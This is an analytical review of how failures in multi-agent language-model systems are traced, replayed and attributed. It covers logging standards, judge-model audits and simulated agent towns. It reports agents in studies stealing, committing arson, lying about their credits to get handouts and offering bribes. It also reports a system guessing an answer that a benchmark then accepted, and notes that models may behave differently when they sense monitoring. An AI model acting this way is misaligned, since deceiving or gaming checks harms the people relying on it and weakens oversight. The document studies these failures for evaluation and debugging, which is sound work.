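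Replaying a successful action doesn't perform it again. Suppose the original log contains a request to create a refund and the reply "refund created". SymTrace returns that reply, but a fresh test database contains no refund. When the billing agent goes live and looks for the refund, it finds none and may pay again, which is the error under investigation. The engineer must restore the database from a snapshot or safely repeat the write. Luan and colleagues included all 536 failures without checking which depended on such outside changes, so missing changes may explain some of the differences after the replayed part.

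### Repair or a lucky second attempt

Developers often test a repair by running the task again and seeing whether it succeeds. But a rerun changes the whole history as well as the part that the developer meant to repair. Luan and colleagues therefore compared several methods on the same failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the task with no guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
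| Rerun after the system reflects on its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay to a random event, then intervene | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay to the last event, then intervene | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay to a suspicious event, then intervene with specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than simply retrying. The most successful method checks for four symptoms during the run: breaking one of the task's rules, repeating steps without progress, ignoring an unresolved problem, and acting inconsistently with the plan. When a judge model finds an event suspicious enough, SymTrace replays the run up to that event and adds advice for the symptom.

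The result for random events shows that replay alone doesn't account for the 20.15% repair rate. The gain comes from choosing a better event, giving better advice or both, and the experiment can't separate the two.

A successful run can also fail when repeated. The researchers repeated each of 54 successful runs three times. At least one repetition failed for 39 of them, and 85 of the 162 repetitions failed. Since the ensembles had solved only about one task in nine, some of the original successes were probably lucky.

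A rerun may produce an accepted answer without repairing the original failure. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The system never obtained the weather records, but in one rerun it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

### Predicting which events are worth replaying

An engineer who doesn't know which event caused a failure could replay the run once for each event, leaving that event out. This costs more for longer runs because they need more replays. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, June 2026) describes a method that predicts which events would matter, so the engineer can test those first.

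Their program turns a trace into a graph of messages, tool calls, memory writes and other events. It calculates 13 features of each event, such as how central it is in the graph, how new its content is and whether it persists in memory. A model made of many small decision trees uses these features to rank the events. The researchers trained it on replays that removed one event at a time, measuring how much the outcome and the later course of the run changed. Once trained, the model ranks events without replays or a language model.

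The data contained 163,815 events from 37 families of traces. On families absent from its training data, the program's top five events included on average 93% of those that replay had ranked highest. A simpler formula using the same features found 73%, and a random choice of five found 45%. The high random score makes the other two less impressive and suggests that many traces contained few events to choose from.

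The replays behind the training data were deterministic, so removing an event always had the same effect. With live models, as SymTrace's results show, the effect can change from one continuation to the next, so the training data would need several continuations per event. The replays also only removed events, and an event that looks unimportant when removed might matter a great deal if the engineer corrected it instead. Most of the traces came from adapted question-answering, summarisation and programming datasets, not from working ensembles.

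Cha and colleagues also tested the approach on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs in which people marked the decisive mistake. These traces lack several of the features the approach uses, so the researchers trained a new version on simpler features. It picked the exact step in 37% of the automatically generated runs, which averaged about 9 steps, and in 24% of the hand-crafted ones, which averaged about 52. Random guessing would find 14% and 5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, scored 39% and 19%. The method is an inexpensive way to decide where to look first, but its first choice was wrong in most of these runs. A month of support work would give it far more steps to choose from.

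## Seeing what passes between agents

An engineer can replay only the events that the harness recorded. Suppose that on day 20 the billing agent refunds a customer the full €480 for an annual subscription, when the company owed only €200 for the unused months. Finding out why depends on the system's observability, which is how much someone can reliably infer from the record about what happened and why.

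### Five layers of observability

A trace contains the recorded messages, tool calls, memory writes and other events of a run. It answers some questions about the refund much better than others:

| Layer | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did the billing agent call the payment tool? | A record of the call |
| Content | What had the agents written about annual subscriptions? | The full text of messages and notes |
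| Cause | Would the refund have been €200 without a particular note? | Repeated continuations with and without the note |
| Reason | Which rule was the billing agent following? | Its written reasoning is a clue, but not proof |
| Outside effect | Did the customer receive €480? | The bank's records |

Suppose the company has the full text of every message, note and tool call. On day 12, the repair agent wrote "Annual plans: refund in full" in the queue. On day 15, the triage agent's weekly summary repeated a similar rule from an old ticket. The customer's email also demanded €480. All three texts were in the billing agent's context when it paid. The agent may have followed any of them, or it may have misread the subscription's start date, and the company can't tell which from the log.

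The engineer could remove the repair agent's note and continue the run several times to see whether the error recurs. But if the note and the summary were each enough to cause the error, it would still occur after either one was removed. An engineer who removed only one text at a time could then wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Testing every combination of three texts takes 2³ = 8 versions of the history, and continuing each version ten times takes 80 runs. Testing every combination of 20 texts would take more than a million versions.

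Asking the billing agent for its reason takes less work but is less reliable, because the explanation is another output of the same model and may point to a note that had no effect on the payment.

### What a useful trace records

Many logs record what agents wrote but not what they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the missing inputs matter. The study collected 220 failed runs from two ensembles and a coding agent, keeping the full input to every step. An agent searched each trace for the component that caused the failure and the step at which failure became inevitable.

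| What the trace contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Losing the inputs made finding the faulty step suffer more than finding the faulty agent, probably because an agent's role often suggests that it is responsible even when the exact mistake is not visible. Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 failures in Who&When, the collection Cha and colleagues used, whose logs contain only outputs. They judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of these failures.

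A trace of the support desk should therefore record memory reads as well as writes. The write on day 12 shows that the bad rule was in the queue, but only a read shows that the billing agent received it before paying. Each read record must also include the note's version number. If the repair agent corrected its note on day 18, a record that the billing agent opened "note 31" doesn't show which version it saw. Models, prompts and tools need version numbers for the same reason.

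Each event also needs its own identifier and the identifiers of its parents, the events that led directly to it. Suppose the triage agent sends three escalations about the same customer and the repair agent answers "done". Without a parent identifier, nobody can tell which escalation the repair agent answered.

### Why timestamps do not establish influence

Timestamps can put events in the wrong order when the clocks on different machines disagree. Suppose the repair agent's clock is two seconds behind the billing agent's. The billing agent reads a ticket at 14:00:02, and the repair agent adds a note to it one second later. The slow clock stamps the note 14:00:01, so the note appears in the trace before the read, as if the billing agent could have seen it.

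Even perfect clocks would not show whether one event influenced another. Suppose the billing agent reads the ticket at 14:00:00 and calls its model to decide what to do. The repair agent adds a note at 14:00:05, and the billing agent pays at 14:00:10 without looking at the ticket again. The note came before the payment but could not have influenced it.

In 1978 Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that does not depend on clocks. An event a "happened before" an event b, written a → b, if at least one of these conditions holds:

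1. Both events occur in the same agent, and a comes first.
2. Event a sends a message, and b receives it.
3. There is an event c such that a → c and c → b.

If neither a → b nor b → a, the two events are concurrent, even if one occurred hours earlier. In a shared queue, writing a note counts as sending a message, and reading that version of the note counts as receiving it. The late note and the payment are concurrent because no chain of messages or reads leads from one to the other.

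A harness can use vector clocks to work out whether event a happened before event b, written a → b. Each agent keeps a list with one counter for every agent. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to everything it sends or writes. When it receives a message or reads a note, it also raises each of its counters to the attached value if that is higher. The relation a → b holds exactly when no counter in the list recorded at a is higher than the matching counter at b, and at least one is lower.

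Each pair lists the billing agent's counter first and the repair agent's second. The first read is (1, 0), the note is (0, 1) and the payment is (2, 0). The note and the payment are concurrent because the payment has the higher first counter and the note has the higher second one. If the billing agent had read the ticket again before paying, that second read would have been (2, 1) and the payment (3, 1). Neither of the note's counters would then have been higher than the payment's, so the note would have happened before the payment.

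Even then, the relation shows only that the note could have influenced the payment. It is most useful for ruling out possible causes, but only if the trace covers every channel. If the repair agent phones a customer who then emails the billing agent, and nobody records the call, the two agents' actions may look concurrent.

The happened-before relation also rules out fewer possible causes as a run gets longer. If all three agents read the whole queue every morning, almost everything written there in the first 19 days happened before the refund on day 20 and so could have influenced it.

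### Tracing standards for agents

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit, the span, records one operation's start and end and usually links to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies how to record an agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. The version from before the conventions moved to a separate repository lists eight operations, including calling a model, invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving data. None is specifically for writing to memory, although a harness could record a write as a tool call.

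The conventions were still in development in December 2026, so names may change. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, explains that traces omit message text and tool inputs unless a developer chooses to include them. A default trace would show that the billing agent called its model and then the payment tool, but it would not contain the bad rule or the amount. This default is sensible because prompts contain customers' personal data and can exceed the size limits of the systems that store traces, which often have weaker access controls than the company's own database.

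Fields with the same name can also mean different things. As Holloran points out, OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's excludes it. If a developer plots both counts on the same chart, a call to Anthropic that relies heavily on cached text looks almost free.

Support for the standard is spreading. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reported that Anthropic added a way to export agent traces in this format in October 2026. But OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that connecting each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and describes an attempt to have agents do much of the work. There is still no common way to record everything that passes between agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust*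 (2026), a survey, found that few formats cover all three of memory reads and writes, messages between agents, and changes outside the system.

### Thirteen million tokens

A complete trace is useful only if somebody can read it. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs released Transect, a program that helps evaluators analyse long runs. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, call the range of things that evaluators can reliably see or infer the "observability envelope", and describe four pressures that narrow it:

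- **Opacity within a run.** A final score hides abandoned strategies, recoveries and attempts to cheat.
- **Limited human attention.** The time that experts have for reading does not grow with the length or number of transcripts.
- **Too few repetitions.** Long runs are expensive, so evaluators can rarely afford enough of them for reliable statistics.
- **Uncertainty about the setup.** It is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the harness.

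Ensembles make all four problems worse. For example, agents working in parallel produce more text in the same time, and each run uses more of the budget.

Transect mainly addresses the first two pressures. It puts a transcript on a timeline with one position for each output, and the user selects which attempts to analyse. Programs called scanners then go through the text. Some extract facts the harness recorded, such as compactions and token counts. Others use a judge model to assign labels from a list the user defined for that type of evaluation. Transect stores the results in tables and produces a report in which every label links to the passage it describes.

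Pilditch and colleagues tried this on a run from CRUX, a project in which an agent gets a research brief based on a finished but unpublished paper and has to write its own paper. A human operator helps only with practical problems. The main agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, made 554 tool calls and deployed sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from the operator and went through eight compactions. The agents generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to sub-agents.

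At 0.75 words per token, that is 9.75 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 650 hours, or about 16 working weeks. Reading only the main agent's 11% would take about 72 hours but leave out most of the work. These estimates are rough because much of a transcript is code and tool output, which people read at a different speed from prose.

The report showed that the run began with a long stretch of operational work, much of it on permissions and tools. Reviewing and writing the manuscript later took about three quarters of the tokens. The judge labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs "Hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, but the judge could also have missed some because it had to choose a single main label for each output.

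Another scanner looked for cases in which one agent session read a file written by another. It found 922, two thirds of which involved the folder containing the manuscript. In 558 cases, neither fixed rules nor a judge model could establish the purpose of the read. The scanner also missed some shell commands and direct messages, so it probably undercounted the exchanges. As Pilditch and colleagues note, these records show that a session accessed a file, but not whether it used what it found.

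The timeline can also suggest causes that aren't there. For four of the eight compactions, a new phase of work began within ten tool calls of the compaction. But the judge divided the 580 outputs into 129 phases, so a new one began about every four or five outputs anyway. The researchers report only that these events occurred close together, not that compaction caused the new phases.

### Letting a model do the reading

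A judge model can read 13 million tokens, but somebody still has to check its labels. In the CRUX run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times and gave the same label every time for about 82% of them. This measures the judge's consistency, not its correctness, because a judge that always mistook debugging for research would also give the same label every time. The judge was also the same model as the main agent, so it may have overlooked the same things.

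Transect can also compare several judge models, but the models may make the same mistakes. Testing whether their judgments are correct requires labels from people who have read the passages, and Pilditch and colleagues had none for this run.

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages contain a false refund rule. A judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would report 18 real cases and 499 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its reports would be right.

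The analyst's choices also affect the results. An analyst who can choose between three judge models, four sets of labels and two ways of dividing the text has 24 possible analyses and may report the most striking one. The CRUX analysis might have found more hypothesising if it had allowed several labels per output. Transect keeps the labels, definitions, prompts and judges' replies so that others can check them, and it can test whether renaming a category changes the results. Analysts can still try several sets of labels before settling on one, so they should fix the labels before they see the run and report any later changes.

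### Errors behind a clean database

Testers need to do much of this reading because, as *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found, the final database often doesn't show every error. In one example, Alice asks an airline's agent to add a bag to a booking that belongs to Bob. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The database looks exactly as it would if Bob had asked, so the error is visible only in the conversation.

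AgenTest collects business rules from an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a language model's general knowledge of the business. It produced 551 specific rules for the airline, retail and telecom agents in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Human reviewers judged 88% of the rules correct. For each rule it could test, AgenTest prepared a suitable database and a simulated customer, then ran three conversations. In two, the customer made the rule harder to follow, for example by agreeing to a change before hearing the details.

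The agents broke 89 rules when running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when running on Qwen-3.8-Flash. The benchmark's own tasks exposed only 5 and 8 violations, respectively. In 60% of the DeepSeek runs with an error and 59% of the Qwen runs with an error, the error could not be detected from the final database. Some of these runs (42% and 37% of all runs with an error) left the database unchanged, and the others produced a state that an agent could also have reached legitimately.

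These percentages don't measure how often everyday errors are invisible, because AgenTest deliberately provokes errors. When the simulated customers behaved normally, the DeepSeek agents broke only 6 rules. The experiment also tested each agent alone, whereas in an ensemble, an agent's own conversation may not be enough to reveal the error. If the triage agent forwards Alice's request as "add a bag to this booking", the billing agent's log would not show that the request came from Alice. A tester would have to follow the parent identifiers back to her message.

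The study also provides the comparison with human judgement that the CRUX analysis lacked. Two of the researchers reviewed all 1,512 DeepSeek runs and confirmed 161 (83%) of the 195 in which AgenTest had reported violations. AgenTest's verdicts matched theirs in 97.6% of runs, but this overstates how well it detects violations, because a checker that never reported any would have matched in about 89%. But AgenTest seems to have missed only about two violations.

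Ordinary programs perform most of its checks, including 85% of those in the conversations with normal customers. One such check compares the customer's identity with the owner of a booking. A judge model performs the rest and must quote the trace, and a program confirms that the quotations are real. IntellAgent, an earlier system that relies on a judge model, was right in only 93 of its 200 reports. Fixed checks alone are not enough either. Of the 28 failures that τ²-bench's own scoring reported, reviewers confirmed only 7 as broken rules, perhaps because an agent can fail a task without breaking any rule.

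### Which agent, and which step

Finding where an error began is harder than detecting that it occurred. Early work mostly classified failures. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input. Who&When, published the same year, instead tests whether a method can find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The first methods gave a language model the log and identified the right step in 5% to 7% of the longer, hand-crafted logs, where random guessing would find 4%.

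*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more accurate method, EMFA. It starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps whose information contributed to it. A language model then follows these steps forwards and notes where an error appears, spreads or gets corrected. EMFA also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. These searches leave at most four candidates, and a model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

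EMFA generally requires evidence that a later step used information from an earlier one before treating it as dependent on that step. It does not infer dependence from order alone. Removing the part that follows errors from step to step reduced accuracy on the hand-crafted logs from 33% to 2%.

More recent models do fairly well without such a method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by asking them directly to identify the decisive step.

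| Method | Hand-crafted logs: agent | Hand-crafted logs: step | Automatically generated logs: agent | Automatically generated logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

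The results for EMFA and the newer models are not directly comparable. EMFA used all 58 hand-crafted and 126 generated logs, while the percentages for the newer models suggest test sets about half that size. Small differences also mean little with so few logs. EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best method on the hand-crafted logs is two logs out of 58.

The best methods usually name the right agent, but on the longer logs they miss the exact step in at least six out of ten cases. Replaying the run helps a little. When Chen and colleagues let their search agent rerun the system from suspected steps, its accuracy on their own benchmark rose from 30% to 33%.

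A model's internal activity may also contain information about a mistake that its answer leaves out. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models as they processed the logs. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the generated logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Some of that gain may come from learning where in a log the labelled mistakes tend to occur. The approach also requires access to the model's internals, which the support company doesn't have for the models it rents.

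Experts don't always agree on the decisive step either. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Part of the difficulty is deciding what responsibility means. Suppose the triage agent writes a false refund rule, and the billing agent applies it without checking, although its instructions require a check. The triage agent made the decisive error under Who&When's definition, because correcting its rule would have prevented the bad refund. Chen and colleagues would choose the billing agent, because the run could still have recovered until that agent skipped the check. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents and steps, so its labels could include both agents.

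The company should probably fix both, so a short list of possible causes is more useful here than a single one. Current methods can produce such a list for short runs, and replay with a system such as SymTrace can then test it. Evidence for longer runs is scarce. The longest hand-crafted logs have 130 steps, while the main agent alone made 554 tool calls in the CRUX run.

### Limits that better logs do not remove

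Some agents may belong to other organisations. If a customer's agent asks for a refund, the support company can see the agent's messages but not its instructions, its memory or the texts it read. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the faulty step is much harder to find without this information. Organisations could agree to share traces, but each would have to reveal its prompts and customer data to the others.

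Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody logs, such as a temporary file or a direct connection between two programs. A company can close or record the channels it knows about, but an outsider can still miss the meaning of a recorded message. For example, over several weeks the agents might start using "priority 3" for customers who complain often, and someone reading a single ticket would have no reason to suspect it.

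Privacy limits how much of a trace the company can keep. A full trace contains everything the agents read, including the code for the customer's office alarm. If the customer asks the company to delete the code, the company must delete it from the trace too, which may remove evidence that an engineer needs to explain a later error. Replacing names and codes with placeholders preserves some of that evidence, but it can hide the kind of mismatch that would reveal Alice's request about Bob's booking.

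Observation can also change the behaviour under study. Recording every read takes time, and a small delay can change which agent reaches the queue first. Agents that can read the trace may treat it as another set of notes, which would make it part of their state. A model that recognises signs of monitoring or testing may act more carefully. The company could turn detailed logging off in some runs and use the payment database to compare refunds with and without it. That would show whether logging changes what the agents pay out, but not whether it changes what they write to one another.

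## What long simulations and field studies can show

Logs from one support desk can't show how groups of agents behave more generally. To study this, researchers have built artificial worlds for agents, and have given them real tasks on the open internet and tracked what they did. Both kinds of study last longer than a typical benchmark and reveal more unexpected behavior, but they make it harder to determine why anything happened.

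### Control and realism

In a controlled test, only the things the tester chose to vary change, so a difference in the results has few possible explanations. A realistic test includes whatever would affect the system in use, even things nobody thought to add. More of one usually means less of the other, because a tester can't control what real customers do or what appears on websites and in the news.

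*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled experiment in which five agents, running on small models, play 30 rounds of a survival game. Agents use energy for every token they generate, and larger models use more per token. Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions correctly, and an agent that runs out stays inactive until another agent donates some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's. They changed one feature at a time, for example removing memory or adding a way to sabotage others that uses little energy, and ran each of the 12 resulting conditions with the same five random seeds.

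Agents with the shared goal donated energy to revive others, sometimes shutting themselves down in the process. Little besides the stated goal differed between the two conditions, so the goal is the likely cause. Larger models used more energy than they earned, even when the researchers deducted the same amount per token from every model, so their higher per-token rate can't fully explain the deficit. These agents earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions, which no real agent does to keep running, and it is unknown whether they would help one another in a support desk.

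### Five worlds for fifteen days

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave up much of that control in *Emergence World*. They work at Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Fortune, 2026), and built a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Its ten agents have access to over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. Each agent keeps a record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships. Agents constantly lose energy, must spend credits to recharge, and die if their energy reaches zero. They earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. Proposals can change the constitution, add a tool or remove an agent, and they take effect if they win 70% of the vote.

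The researchers ran five of these worlds, each for up to 15 days. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth world mixed three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The map, roles, rules, tools, weather and news schedule were the same in every world, and every agent began with three credits, an empty memory and neutral relationships.

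Eleven measures describe each world: survival, crimes (successful punches, thefts and arson), voting, places visited, tools used, public writing, relationships, the economy, additions to the constitution, dishonesty, and tools the agents invented. The table shows four of them. Its crime totals come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Public posts |
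|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 249 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 281 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 360 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 | 12 |

For the mixed world, the paper's agent-by-agent breakdown adds up to only 237 violations, and neither document explains the difference.

The crime totals are easy to misread because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. The Gemini world had 683 crimes in 150 agent-days, or 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok world had 183 in at most 40 agent-days, or at least 4.6 per agent per day. The two were about equally violent while they lasted, but all the Gemini agents survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they failed to take the actions needed to stay alive. The Claude world looks best in the table, but its agents passed proposals with 98% of votes in favour.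 On the researchers' scale, anything above 85% suggests that voters are approving proposals as a formality.

The designers also gave the agents reasons to misbehave. Each agent has an "influence" level to maintain, and the instructions list punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, while adding that violence is criminal. The designers also told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. A count of 683 crimes in a town like this therefore doesn't show how often agents would misbehave in an office. But the Claude agents committed no crimes under the same roles, rules and temptations, so the models did respond differently.

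The paper doesn't show enough runs to establish how reliable that difference is. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" and report that the overall character of each world stayed the same while the numbers varied. They publish one representative run per configuration, without the number of runs or their spread, and they assigned the labels for each world's character themselves. They also acknowledge most of the study's other limits, which include ten agents per world, the same ten roles throughout, and cheaper models in place of each provider's best. The worlds shared a news schedule, but the researchers couldn't control what agents found when they searched the live internet.

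The company also has a commercial interest in its post's conclusion that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI, because it sells AI to businesses. However, the researchers released their prompts and logs, so outsiders can check much of what they claim. The study attracted wide attention, and the OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) is an entry about it in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

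### The same model in different company

The study's most interesting claim is that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compare the share of its agents' actions that broke the rules in a world containing only that model's agents with the share in the mixed world.

| Model | Rate in its own world | Rate in the mixed world | Violations in the mixed world |
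|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

The Grok agents' violation rate fell to about a tenth. The researchers suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. That may be right, but one Grok agent, Blackbox, committed nine of the ten violations, and another committed the tenth. Agents that share a world are not independent observations, a problem the design effect quantifies, so this compares one world with one other.

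The agents' roles also differed. Grok ran all ten characters in the Grok world, but only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed world. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were heavily involved in the fighting on the Grok world's first evening, ran on Gemini there. Grok's rate may have dropped partly because it no longer played the most quarrelsome characters. A fairer comparison would follow the same three characters in both worlds. Role doesn't fully explain the violations either, since the mixed world's conflict mediator committed only three, while the strategist, Flora, and the behaviour analyst, Mira, committed 216 between them.

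Akkil and colleagues offer one comparison of different models in the same role. Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude. But the first figure comes from the Grok world and the second from the mixed world, so the models running the other agents differed as well as Kade's.

Emergence AI writes that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics" when placed with agents running on other models. This claim also rests on Kade, and on a single day of its behavior. By day 10, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. It broke no rules before or after that day, and the other Claude agent never broke any.

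In the Claude world, Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions. At its mixed-world rate of 3 in 4,122, the expected number would be 1.3, but an agent with that rate would still commit none about a quarter of the time if violations were independent. The three violations came in a single burst, so the difference in rates is even weaker evidence that Kade's behaviour changed. The threat Kade made at the time is better evidence because it listed the fires. This looks like retaliation, which nobody in the Claude world had provoked. It shows that a test among peaceful neighbours can miss how an agent responds to an attack, but not that Kade absorbed its neighbours' standards.

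Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had come to a natural end or that the population had begun to restrain itself. Emergence AI's post mentions a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died. Mira, one of the agents the town lost, had committed 102 of the 237 violations and cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

To properly test how neighbours affect a character, a researcher would keep the character's role and model fixed, change only its neighbours, and repeat each arrangement in several worlds. Randomly assigning models to roles in each world would stop one model from always playing the conflict mediator.

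### Checking the deception flags

Punches and thefts are logged as tool calls, but lies appear only in text. Akkil and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge to screen all 70,489 actions for lies, in batches of 50. They then checked every deception flag against records of credits, votes and actions.

| World | Flags | Verified | Declared experiments | False | Impossible to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
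| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed world, the judge flagged 28 claims as lies. Only 12 were confirmed, and nine could not be checked, so between 43% and 75% of its flags were correct, depending on how many of those nine were lies. The judge wrongly flagged some truthful reports of theft or fire, apparently because the accusations sounded invented.

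The verified lies were usually pleas for money in which an agent said it had no credits and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed that it still had unspent credits. In the Claude world, agents also spread false claims as part of experiments they had declared beforehand. The researchers left these 11 flags out of the total because it is debatable whether they count as violations.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that the Claude world, which had no crimes, had the most deception. The ledger supports that as a count, but the count depends on how lies are tallied and how long each world ran. One lie told to five agents produces five flags, and the Claude world's 29 flags come from only about six episodes. The Claude world also lasted far longer than Grok's. It had 18 verified lies in 15 days and Grok's had four in about four days, so both had roughly one a day. The audit does establish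 that a count of crimes can miss dishonesty entirely.

Agents talked about corruption much more often than they carried it out. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Across all five worlds, the records contain two confirmed cases of a bought vote and none of a completed bribe.

The audit checked only what the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many lies the judge missed. The judge received at most 300 characters of each action's details and nothing from outside its batch. Several batches failed to run, and the software counted every action in them as innocent. The judge was also from the same model family as the agents in the Gemini world and may have been lenient with them.

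### Which behaviour needed time

The researchers' logs show that in the Grok world, the first punch and the first theft came within 75 minutes of each other on the first evening. Five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of that day, so a one-day test would have caught the rule-breaking. For this world, the logs don't support the researchers' explanation, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

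Other behaviour did appear late, and a test that stopped after a week would have missed most of it. The judge flagged nothing in the Claude world until the tenth date in the log. Kade retaliated on day 10. Flora set fire to three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12. That day, Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed world, published a statistical analysis of 2,110 tool calls, cited four earlier papers by agents in the town, and recorded four predictions to score later.

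But a behaviour that appears late may not have taken long to develop. If a group has a constant 10% chance of starting to lie each day, it will still get through the first nine days without a lie 39% of the time (0.9⁹). One late start in one world therefore can't show whether the behaviour built up slowly or was possible all along and started late by chance.

Snapshots could separate the two. A researcher could save the Claude world on day 9, then start ten continuations from the copy and ten fresh worlds. If lying began within a day in most of the continuations and in none of the fresh worlds, the accumulated state would be the likely cause. A tester could then look for the behaviour in an afternoon by starting from the right state, perhaps even from a seeded history. Long runs would still be needed to find which states are worth testing.

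### Whether the first week predicts the rest

Akkil and colleagues observe that within a week the worlds had clearly diverged and the kind of outcome each would reach was essentially fixed. They suggest that operators could therefore use the first days of a deployment as an early warning. If they are right, the support company could stop a bad month-long run in its first week.

Only three of the five worlds provide evidence, because the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds ended within the week, leaving nothing to predict. For the other three, the judge's daily flags allow a rough check. The flags are raw, unaudited counts of every kind of violation, and the logs cover 17 dates. The forecast extends each world's average over the first seven dates to the remaining dates.

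| World | Flags in the first 7 dates | Forecast for all 17 | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The forecast ranks the three worlds correctly, but a random guess would do so one time in six. The amounts it predicts are far too low, and the Claude world's first-week count gave no sign of the deception that followed. A better method might predict more accurately, but three worlds are too few to test that.

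Running more worlds of the same design wouldn't establish whether the first week gives useful early warning. Every world had a different mix of models, so knowing the mix could have been enough to predict the outcome without any data from the first week. If repeated runs of one configuration always end the same way, as the researchers report, then the first week adds nothing to what the operator knew before starting. Early warning is useful only when the same configuration sometimes goes well and sometimes badly, and the first week shows which will happen.

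A convincing study would therefore run many worlds with the same models and roles. The researchers would choose the early signals, the forecast day and the definition of a bad outcome in advance, then develop the rule on some worlds and test it on others. A perfect record in a small test is weak evidence. If a rule is right in three test worlds out of three, its true error rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 30 out of 30, the limit falls to about 10%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 correct forecasts in a row. The test worlds must also include enough bad outcomes, because a rule that always predicts a good outcome would usually be right if bad ones were rare.

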